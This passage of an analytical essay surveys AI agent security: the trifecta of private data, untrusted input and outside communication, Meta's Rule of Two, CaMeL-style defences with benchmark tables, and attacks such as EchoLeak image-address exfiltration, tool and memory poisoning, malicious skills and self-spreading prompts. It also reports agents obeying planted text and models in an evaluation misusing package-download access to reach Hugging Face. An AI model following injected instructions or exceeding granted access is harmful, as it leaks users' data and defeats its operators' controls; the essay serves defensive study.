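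Because both versions shared their models, instructions and tools, the experiment could show that the choice of framework mattered little, but not that the weaknesses were older than agents. Unit 42 itself attributes part of the risk to language models' limited resistance to prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, and the article ends by saying that general-purpose security mechanisms are insufficient alone and that organisations must adopt purpose-built products such as the company's own. The finding about design and configuration is somewhat more credible because it supports that sales pitch less than a finding of wholly new weaknesses would have.

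A later experiment found that the framework can matter. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a student information system with seven agents and tried 13 attacks on it with each of five models in both frameworks, for 130 tests. The AutoGen version refused 52.3% of the attacks and the CrewAI version 30.8%. Refusal rates varied much less between models, from 38.5% to 46.2%. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen does better because an agent that takes over a task receives the full conversation, while CrewAI's coordinator may reword the request and remove the signs of an attack.

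The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because each combination was tested only once and developers have long since replaced the models. Nguyen and Husain also counted an attack as successful when the agent attempted it, even if something else then blocked it. They were measuring whether agents go along with attackers, whereas Unit 42 was mainly asking what lets an attack do damage. A framework could affect how often agents go along with attackers without being the source of the weaknesses that let an attack do damage.

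### Access that existed before the agent

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks by inheriting access that companies had already granted. *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, by the technology consultancy Convective, describes how this happens. In its example, a team spends two weeks deciding that its agent may read support tickets and propose code changes but never touch the live system. The team then installs the agent in an existing application. The agent runs under that application's account, with all its keys and permissions, so it can access everything the application can, regardless of the team's plan.

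Surplus permissions can sit unused for years until an agent's goal or a stranger's text leads the agent to them. This argument implies that the company should list the application's credentials before deciding what the agent is for, remove any that aren't needed, and give the agent its own identity. Security teams were already doing all of this before agents arrived.

The argument better explains how far an attack can spread than why it starts. It also doesn't rule out new risk from agents. A ten-year-old permission becomes riskier if anyone who can send an email can now try to use it. Neither Cosgrove nor Convective reports how many agent incidents involve inherited access.

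Novack (2025), who works for the security vendor Aiceberg, makes a rough count of old and new threats in *Agentic AI Security*. Novack compared 25 threats from lists by OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, with STRIDE, a standard scheme for classifying threats. Seven could fall into two categories that Novack had to add, misunderstanding and lack of accountability. That would make most of the list familiar, but prompt injection counts as a single entry, and Novack puts it among the threats that need new controls. The number of familiar entries is therefore a poor guide to how much of the danger is familiar.

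### Harm within the permissions

Analysts reply that an agent can do harm through permitted actions alone, and the vendor Zenity adds that this holds even when a company implements least privilege correctly. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* says existing frameworks are "not sufficient" for agents, and presents the six agencies' guidance as a response to the same problem. This reading is selective, because the agencies tell organisations to use those frameworks. But they also acknowledge gaps in security tools and say that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

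Those who see these as familiar security problems can fairly say that in many of these cases the agent's permission was too broad. If the patching agent had been able to write only where patches go, it could not have deleted the firewall logs. TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* describes Forrester's "least agency" as a version of least privilege for agents.

Older security research also covers more than access. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the intruder may be a legitimate user, and recommended mechanisms that require two separately held keys, so that no single deception is enough. Under this principle, an AI purchasing agent could prepare a payment that a person must release. They also described controls on what people can do with information after they receive it, such as preventing a tax adviser from passing a client's income details to a company that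 compiles mailing lists.

The two sides interpret the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face differently. Forrester's Jeff Pollard uses it to argue for securing intent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to failures of old principles, since the models used access meant for downloading software packages to make arbitrary internet requests. Someone could have closed that route without knowing what the models intended, but would first have had to notice it in a large shared service with many functions.

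The familiar view is harder to defend when the task requires the dangerous permission and the right limits depend on the details. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can declare once which permissions it needs. An agent is given its task as a sentence, and the task may change halfway through. Someone has to turn that sentence into rules that software can enforce, but words such as "sensitive" have no fixed technical meaning. A second model could write the rules, but it could misread the sentence or be compromised by an attack too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating such requests into permissions as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a company that follows the principle of least privilege may still not know the minimum permissions an agent needs.

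## The case for limiting damage instead of listing attacks

A company that doesn't know the minimum permissions its agent needs can still ask what it would lose if an attacker took control of the agent. People who hold the third view start from that question because they think a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. They conclude that a defender should assume some attack will succeed and limit the damage it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for a strict version of this view, in which developers treat the model as untrusted and code outside it checks every action. That code blocks a forbidden action whether it came from a stranger's email, a mistake or a badly chosen goal.

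Supporters of limiting damage take most of their tools from the older research behind the familiar view, but they are more pessimistic about repairing the model itself.

### Why the database fix has no equivalent in a model

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A website that looks up customers by name might build an SQL command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database may run it, letting the attacker read or change everything stored there. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to put in the gap, even if it contains SQL.

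The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. In one example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database can keep commands separate from values, but a model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Marks showing where the CV begins are also tokens, and training can give the model a tendency to treat the CV as data but can't guarantee that it will. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL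 injection.

That argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out building a different kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists building a model that provably separates instructions from data as an open research question. Complete separation might not even be desirable. A database never needs to treat a customer's name as a command, but an agent learning to use an unfamiliar service has to follow the instructions in the service's manual.

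The NCSC article advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after safeguards, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. The article also repeats a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant reading a stranger's message would then have only the stranger's privileges and could not search the inbox.

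### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reduced the problem to three properties of an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Gartner's "no-go zone" has the same three, and the email assistant has all of them.

Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of data theft in AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before the article. The makers promptly fixed almost all of them. Even with expert staff, they usually did so by blocking the route through which the data left, and the weakness in the model remained. People who mix tools from different sources through MCP have no single maker to fix such problems, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

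Blocking every route by which an agent could send out stolen data is difficult. A tool that loads an image or fetches a web page can include the data in the address it requests, and Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless. Defenders may therefore end up listing routes instead of attacks. This is still easier, because the owner can block everything and then permit a few routes. But a permitted route can have an unexpected use, as Claude Code's approval of the ping command showed.

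The trifecta also covers only theft. An injected instruction to delete every appointment in a calendar needs no way out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the third ability to include changing the state of a system. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following abilities within one session:

- processing untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
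- changing state or communicating externally

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot". Two of its suggestions, accepting mail only from trusted senders and sending it only to trusted recipients, match the Frontier Model Forum's restrictions on the email assistant. Meta would also let the bot write to other people once a person has checked the draft. The remaining suggestion is to run the bot in a test environment without real data, where it would be of little use for managing someone's inbox. Meta says an agent that needs all three abilities in one session should not run without supervision. Some tasks can be divided, though. An agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

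Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while there was no reliable defence. He soon added a reservation on Hacker News, under the name simonw. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it handles untrusted input and can change state but has no private data, yet such an agent can still do harm. For example, an assistant that cannot read the inbox but can send mail could send fraudulent messages in the user's name. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover the milder effects of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

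### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) lets an agent keep abilities that the Rule of Two would take away, but stops untrusted text from deciding how the agent uses them. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published the design in 2025, building on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Schneier's 2025 post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* describes the result as a set of boundaries that hold even if an attacker compromises one of the AI components.

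*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to tell Bob about a meeting and find his address in a chat channel.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a three-line program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the channel's messages, ask the quarantined model to find Bob's address in them, and send Bob the message. At this point nothing has fetched any messages.
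2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages and tags them with their source and with who may read them. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The address carries a record of the untrusted messages it came from.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool. The policy is a Python function that looks at the requested action, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the action.

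Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward private files. The program has no line for forwarding files, and the quarantined model has no tools for doing so. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data may influence which of the planned steps run but cannot add new ones. It would also protect the email assistant when the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, because the program would fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result, with no step that sends anything.

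A smarter attacker would post a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the message to the attacker. To prevent this, a policy can use the tags to refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address if it came from the same channel.

### The price in unfinished work

CaMeL's developers tested it in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals set in simulated office work, Slack, banking and travel. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded. One was arguably a scoring error, since the agent had only quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark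 counted the matching text as a successful attack. In the other, the agent followed an instruction in a file to make a payment, which CaMeL's developers regard as outside the threats it is meant to stop.

The drawback looks larger in later tests. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. They also tested RANDORI, their own agent of similar design, whose enforcement is always on.

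| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
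| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 432 of 432 |

Turning on the policies stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them, but CaMeL then completed only a little over half as many tasks as before. With only 16 different tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points or more in either direction. The benchmark may also understate the value of policies, because in about two-thirds of its task-attack pairs, the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The plan stops those attacks without any policy, but a real attacker could concentrate on attacks like those in the other third.

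Committing to a plan in advance can make an agent complete fewer tasks, even without policies. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, it reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a record missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The smaller drop for the stronger models suggests that better planning helps, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

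The same team tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of that improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because attacks that adapt to their target had some success against every frontier model in a large trial.

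### Gaps that later designs try to close

The remaining 0.2% came from a weakness in how agents pass requests to each other. In one demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work to others, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A third agent sends messages. All three run CaMeL, and the first two follow their original plans. But the orchestrator pastes the summary, which contains the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner trusts the attacker's instruction and adds the email to its plan.

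The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, works much like a parameterised query. One agent sends another a trusted instruction and, separately, a set of variables that the second agent's planner cannot read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It reduced completion of the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The database fix is therefore useful for agents, but only in the software around the models, and only where each agent has a clear boundary.

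Garby and colleagues found other gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a bank balance determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes, although an unchanged variable can reveal just as much about the balance. CaMeL also lets the planner retry after a failure, in a loop that runs outside the tracked part of the system. An attacker who watches which attempts the policy blocks could in principle extract a secret one bit at a time.

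The team's response was LLMbda, a small programming language for agents with computer-checked proofs of security. Roughly, the main theorem is that if two runs differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see, the observer cannot tell them apart, except possibly by whether the program finishes. RANDORI is written in this language. It first develops its program on an artificial copy of the task, where it can safely correct mistakes, and then runs the finished program on the real data. Its planner can also "endorse" specific untrusted data, approving it in advance for a sensitive use. This helps explain how RANDORI completes about as many tasks with enforcement on as CaMeL does without policies.

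CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. One of its example rules requires approval from an incident response team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT finds the faulty path at the start and returns it to the planner, which can add the approval. Because CaMeLoT approximates how loops behave, it may reject some safe plans.

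### Data labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, now includes a related design as an experimental feature called FIDES. The software labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted and as public or more sensitive, then checks the labels before each sensitive action. The agent doesn't have to write its whole program in advance.

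In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports, and one report contains instructions to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model follows them, FIDES blocks the comment because of the label on the file's contents. By default, FIDES also replaces untrusted text with a reference, and a quarantined model reads the text when the agent needs it.

The labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user named Alex who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both. Only Alex could, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent would not have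 needed approval. GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for such labels, but only for selected tools. Neither announcement reports how often the checks interrupt legitimate work.

### Jobs that need all three abilities

Answering a customer's question from account records requires untrusted input, private data and outside communication. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some of the most wanted uses, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Human approval is the usual solution, but Microsoft says it scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Products are already moving away from it. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that, for several subscription plans, Anthropic has made Claude Code default to auto mode, which relies on a model to assess the agent's actions.

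Labels are better than a flat ban because an agent can have all three abilities and lose one only when the data it has read makes the combination dangerous. But the loss can last, as in FIDES, where once untrusted text enters the agent's working context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone removes that text. An agent that handles email all day would reach that state with the first message from a stranger, and would then need approval for any action that requires a trusted context.

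### Who writes the policies

Organisations also have to decide what the rules should be. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that carries labels from input to output, and write or choose a policy. FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting to label one leaves a gap without warning anyone.

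Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. Their figures for lost work therefore exclude any further tasks that a company's own policies would block. Writing better policies may not recover all of those tasks. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a separate system that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require moving data in ways that no secure policy would permit.

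### False content inside a valid plan

Both successful attacks on RANDORI targeted the same task, reading a file and making the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a fraudulent payment request, and the agent did what its user had asked. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's 2025 evaluation was the same case. RANDORI blocks the attack if its planner cannot endorse the file's contents, but then it cannot pay a genuine bill from a file either. The label records only where the request came from, so it cannot be used to judge whether the bill is real.

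The problem grows when an agent works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type like a person. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it expects. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

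An attacker can exploit those branches. Most plans for using the web include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one. The quarantined model misidentified the advertisement as a cookie notice, the program took the matching branch, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. A policy on clicking can do little to prevent it, because the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each method. They expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic, and CaMeL's designers had tried not to depend on such safeguards.

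## How attacks on agents work, and which of them are new

Gartner's warning about "new attack vectors" could mean that attackers have new routes into a company's systems, or that they have kinds of attack that were never used against older software. Attackers can use an old technique through a new route, so it helps to trace an attack from start to finish before calling it new.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on an agent into six stages. First, the attacker inserts malicious content into, for example, a web page, a tool description or a skill. The agent then comes across it by browsing, searching its memory or installing something. It may interpret the content as an instruction or as reliable evidence, and plan accordingly. The content activates when the agent calls a tool, edits a file or sends data because of it. The effects may then persist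 in memory or spread to other agents. In the last stage, the defender has to detect the attack, contain it and repair the damage.

An attack can be planted in an agent long before it takes effect, and the two steps can involve different parts of the agent. Truong-Le and colleagues collected attacks published up to July 2026. Of the 34 that poisoned a memory or a searchable store of documents, 31 took effect only when the agent recalled the planted content. A check at the time of planting may find nothing wrong because the agent hasn't yet acted on the planted content, and by the time the damage occurs, the original document may no longer be in the prompt. Delay alone doesn't make an attack new, since programmers were hiding logic bombs, code that waits for a date or an event, long before agents existed.

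### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. An outsider could steal data by sending a single email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything.

| Stage | What happened in EchoLeak |
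|---|---|
| Insertion | The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot |
| Exposure | The recipient later asked Copilot a question, and it retrieved the email as relevant |
| Interpretation | The model treated the attacker's text as instructions |
| Activation | Copilot put internal data into the address of an image, which the browser requested automatically |
| Persistence | The email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again |
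| Recovery | The researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers |

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The researchers had to get past several defences, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions.

EchoLeak sent data out through the address of a remote image, which is an old technique. Marketers have long put tiny images in emails to learn who opens them, and many mail programs block remote images for that reason. A marketer's image address is fixed when the email is sent, but in EchoLeak the victim's own assistant wrote the address and put data in it that the attacker had never seen.

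Some attacks on deployed agents look even older. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which people manipulated Meta's customer support agents with false or misleading information. The closest older attack is lying to a human support worker.

### Tool poisoning

An attacker who publishes a tool, or takes over one that people already use, can add an instruction to its description. The model reads the instruction while planning and may treat it as a requirement of the task. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because its description can include a rule for using a different tool. For example, the rule could lead the model to send a message to the wrong person through a legitimate email tool.

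In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks through poisoned tool descriptions work. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned description. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of an action the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often than those that added a separate action. Every model refused outright less than 3% of the time.

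Wang and colleagues call tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, but they found that the two aren't interchangeable. They took attacks that an older benchmark had hidden in tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions. Against one model, Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The likely reason is that the model reads a tool output just as it chooses its next step, whereas an attack in a description sits among many other descriptions from the start and has no effect unless it also tells the model when to act.

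Attackers may succeed more often by altering a tool the agent already trusts than by offering a new one. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models and checked for real effects, such as new files, in a sealed environment. Success rates ranged from 72.3% to 99.7%. Altered versions of existing tools succeeded in 95.2% of runs, and newly introduced tools in 82.8%. The researchers suggest that models, like people, scrutinize familiar tools less. But the two sets of attacks also justified the malicious step to the model in different ways, and that difference in wording could explain some of the gap.

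Both teams used models that developers have since replaced, and both found that attacks often succeeded more against more capable models, apparently because those models follow instructions more carefully. Newer models only partly fit that pattern. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios, running each model in 11 agent frameworks and also without a framework. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the test were all below 2%, while two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one, with a rate of 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 21.6% for its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think that each developer's investment in safety training matters more than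 a model's size or age.

Their definition of success is broad. The planted secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of the attacks they counted as successful. Most of the rest got as far as a tool call, often to a dummy tool that recorded the call without sending anything. Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it first identified the text as a prompt injection and then did what the text asked.

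The choice of framework made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of how they handle tools, such as rejecting duplicate names. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for suspicious content. This matches Unit 42's earlier finding that the choice of framework was not the main source of weakness.

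Better models also don't fix flaws in the protocol. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that relied on a persuasive description worked about as often or less often on the newer models, and one attack's success rate fell from 35% to 17%. Two attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol always succeeded against the older models and still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer ones.

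The older attack closest to a poisoned tool is the Trojan horse, a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one. Attackers have long slipped such programs into the public collections that developers download software from. But a Trojan horse has to run to do harm, so a company can scan its code or confine it to a sandbox. A poisoned tool's code may be harmless, and a sandbox around that tool doesn't help when a different, trusted tool does the damage.

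### Memory poisoning

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed that a few bad entries in an agent's memory can be enough to compromise it. The attack targeted three agents, which handled driving, question answering and healthcare records. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned, and it barely affected the agents' normal performance. However, the attacker needed write access to the memory, which a company can prevent by controlling who has it.

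Newer attacks get the agent to write the false entry into its own memory. The attacker plants text in a document that the agent will read for an ordinary task. When the agent, or a separate program that manages its memory, saves information from the session, it includes a false fact about the user, such as a preferred brand or a standing request to send files to a certain place. A later conversation includes the entry but not the document, so the entry looks like something the user once said.

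*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested each step of such an attack separately on six models, using 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change how it talked to the user and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

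The attack works only if the system stores the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it, so the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the three rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored about 6% of the memories about actions that the attack tried to plant. When a later task was on the same subject, the memory manager retrieved 94% of the planted memories in storage, and the model acted on 60% of those it saw. The product is a little over 3%. Claude's protection came almost entirely from how rarely it stored the memories. Across the six models, the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of agent tasks on a related subject, and in no more than 5% of tasks on unrelated ones.

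The team also tried the attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The attacks therefore work outside the lab, but these aren't typical success rates, because the team chose attacks that had already worked in its tests.

How long a false memory lasts depends on the software that stores it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five memory systems by planting one instruction in a single tool result and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. When all the tasks were of the same type, such as banking, the instruction changed the agent's later behaviour in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After another model refined the instruction's wording for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. One system, Graphiti, almost always stored the instruction but retrieved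 it for only about a third of later tasks, because its searches return short facts that often omitted the instruction.

A false memory can also multiply, because an agent that follows it may record what it did and later retrieve that record too. Yang and colleagues saw this in all five systems, and suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like established practice.

These attacks were much weaker when the agent already had a long history. In a version of the test that mixed different types of task, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. Tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the risk to an assistant that someone has used for months. But the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs on the worst-affected system, and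 one success may be enough if the attacker wants something like a bank transfer.

The most similar older attack is stored cross-site scripting. An attacker posts a comment containing code, a website saves it, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who later views the page. That attack also persists and affects people the attacker never contacts. But the website saves the comment as it was written, so its owner can search for code and disable it. A memory system may summarise the attacker's text, merge it with other notes and attribute the result to the user. A filter may then have little left to recognise, and the stored note may not show that it came from a stranger.

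Defenders could have agents remember less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that readily storing and retrieving memories helps agents with long tasks, even though it also exposes them to more poisoning.

### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can harm the user through its scripts or its written instructions. The scripts run on the user's computer like any other program, while the instructions work by getting the agent to use its own tools against the user.

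Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for malicious skills among 98,380 they collected from two community registries in January 2026. Automated scans found suspicious patterns in 4,287, which the team ran in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and manual review confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630 of those collected. One was a calculator that secretly gave an attacker control of the user's machine. One actor had published 54.1% of the malicious skills, using a template to imitate known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

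The true number was probably higher, because the team didn't run the skills that passed the first scan, and it stopped each test after 60 seconds. It also didn't measure how many people had installed the malicious skills, so the count is weak evidence of how much harm they did.

Most of the malicious skills used one of two strategies. Some stole passwords and keys by downloading and running code, while others manipulated the agent through written instructions. Skills that did one were less likely to do the other. The code-based strategy is familiar. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that hid an attack behind an innocent purpose. The largest group was 34 malicious installers. One told users to download a "driver package", which attacked the computer during installation, before anyone had given the agent a task. The attacker didn't need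 to deceive a model. Fake drivers have spread malicious software in much the same way for decades.

Written instructions are harder to deal with. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, which made 202 test cases. Some instructions were plainly destructive, while others were harmful only in certain circumstances. For example, a line in a skill for making presentations told the agent to copy each finished file to a server, which is a backup if the company runs the server but theft if a stranger does.

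The most vulnerable agents carried out up to 80% of the attacks. Repeated attempts helped the attacker. The team tried each plainly harmful instruction five times, varying the skill, the task and the position of the line, and with most models more than half of those instructions worked at least once.

Defences that look for instructions hidden in data do little against malicious skills, because a skill is meant to contain instructions and the defender has to work out which ones are bad. CaMeL and similar designs also work less well, since people install a skill so that someone else's instructions can shape the agent's plan.

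The closest older attack is a malicious browser extension or software package. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that skills differ from these because they start with the user's full privileges and because their instructions can attack without any code. The point about privileges is weaker, since many ordinary packages also run code with the user's privileges during installation. The instructions are a real difference, because a scanner that looks for malicious code won't flag a sentence about backups.

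### Instructions that spread between agents

When several agents work together, each reads what the others write. If an attacker gets one agent to repeat the attacker's text, the next agent receives it from another agent in the group instead of an outsider, as in the Slack example from the previous section.

A more ambitious version instructs each agent to copy the instruction into everything it sends. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already has an entry for prompts that replicate themselves. Other attacks split the malicious content into pieces. Truong-Le and colleagues cite work by Arif, Lou and Zheng, presented at the 2026 ACL conference, on "conjunctive" attacks, which activate only when messages, templates or routes combine across agents. A filter that inspects one message at a time could let every piece through.

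Researchers have tested attacks that pass from one agent to another much less than other attacks. Baek and colleagues found that the experiments in their review mostly involved single agents rather than complex groups. Shaikh and Montaruli tested attacks between agents in only a small part of their study, where 16 of 120 attempts (13.3%) succeeded.

A self-copying instruction keeps spreading only if each affected agent affects more than one other on average. By a rough calculation, if 13.3% of attempts succeeded at every step, each agent would have to pass the instruction to at least eight others. At that rate, the instruction usually would not spread out of control in a small team of agents, but it might if an agent emails a whole department. The real rate would depend heavily on the models. If agents share a vulnerable model, nearly all of them could be affected, while a few resistant agents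 could stop the spread.

The older equivalent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm usually exploits a specific flaw in the receiving software, and a patch for that flaw stops it. Cooperating agents have to read and act on each other's messages, so there may be no single flaw to patch. But a message that works on one model may fail on another, whereas a worm's code works on every machine with the same flaw. Splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces is also an established way to get malicious traffic past network filters.

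### How new each attack is

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, say that agents have "a qualitatively different attack surface" from earlier applications of language models, but they are not comparing agents with software in general. Their survey also covers many ordinary bugs, citing a study that found 19 flaws, across 11 frameworks, that could let an attacker run code.

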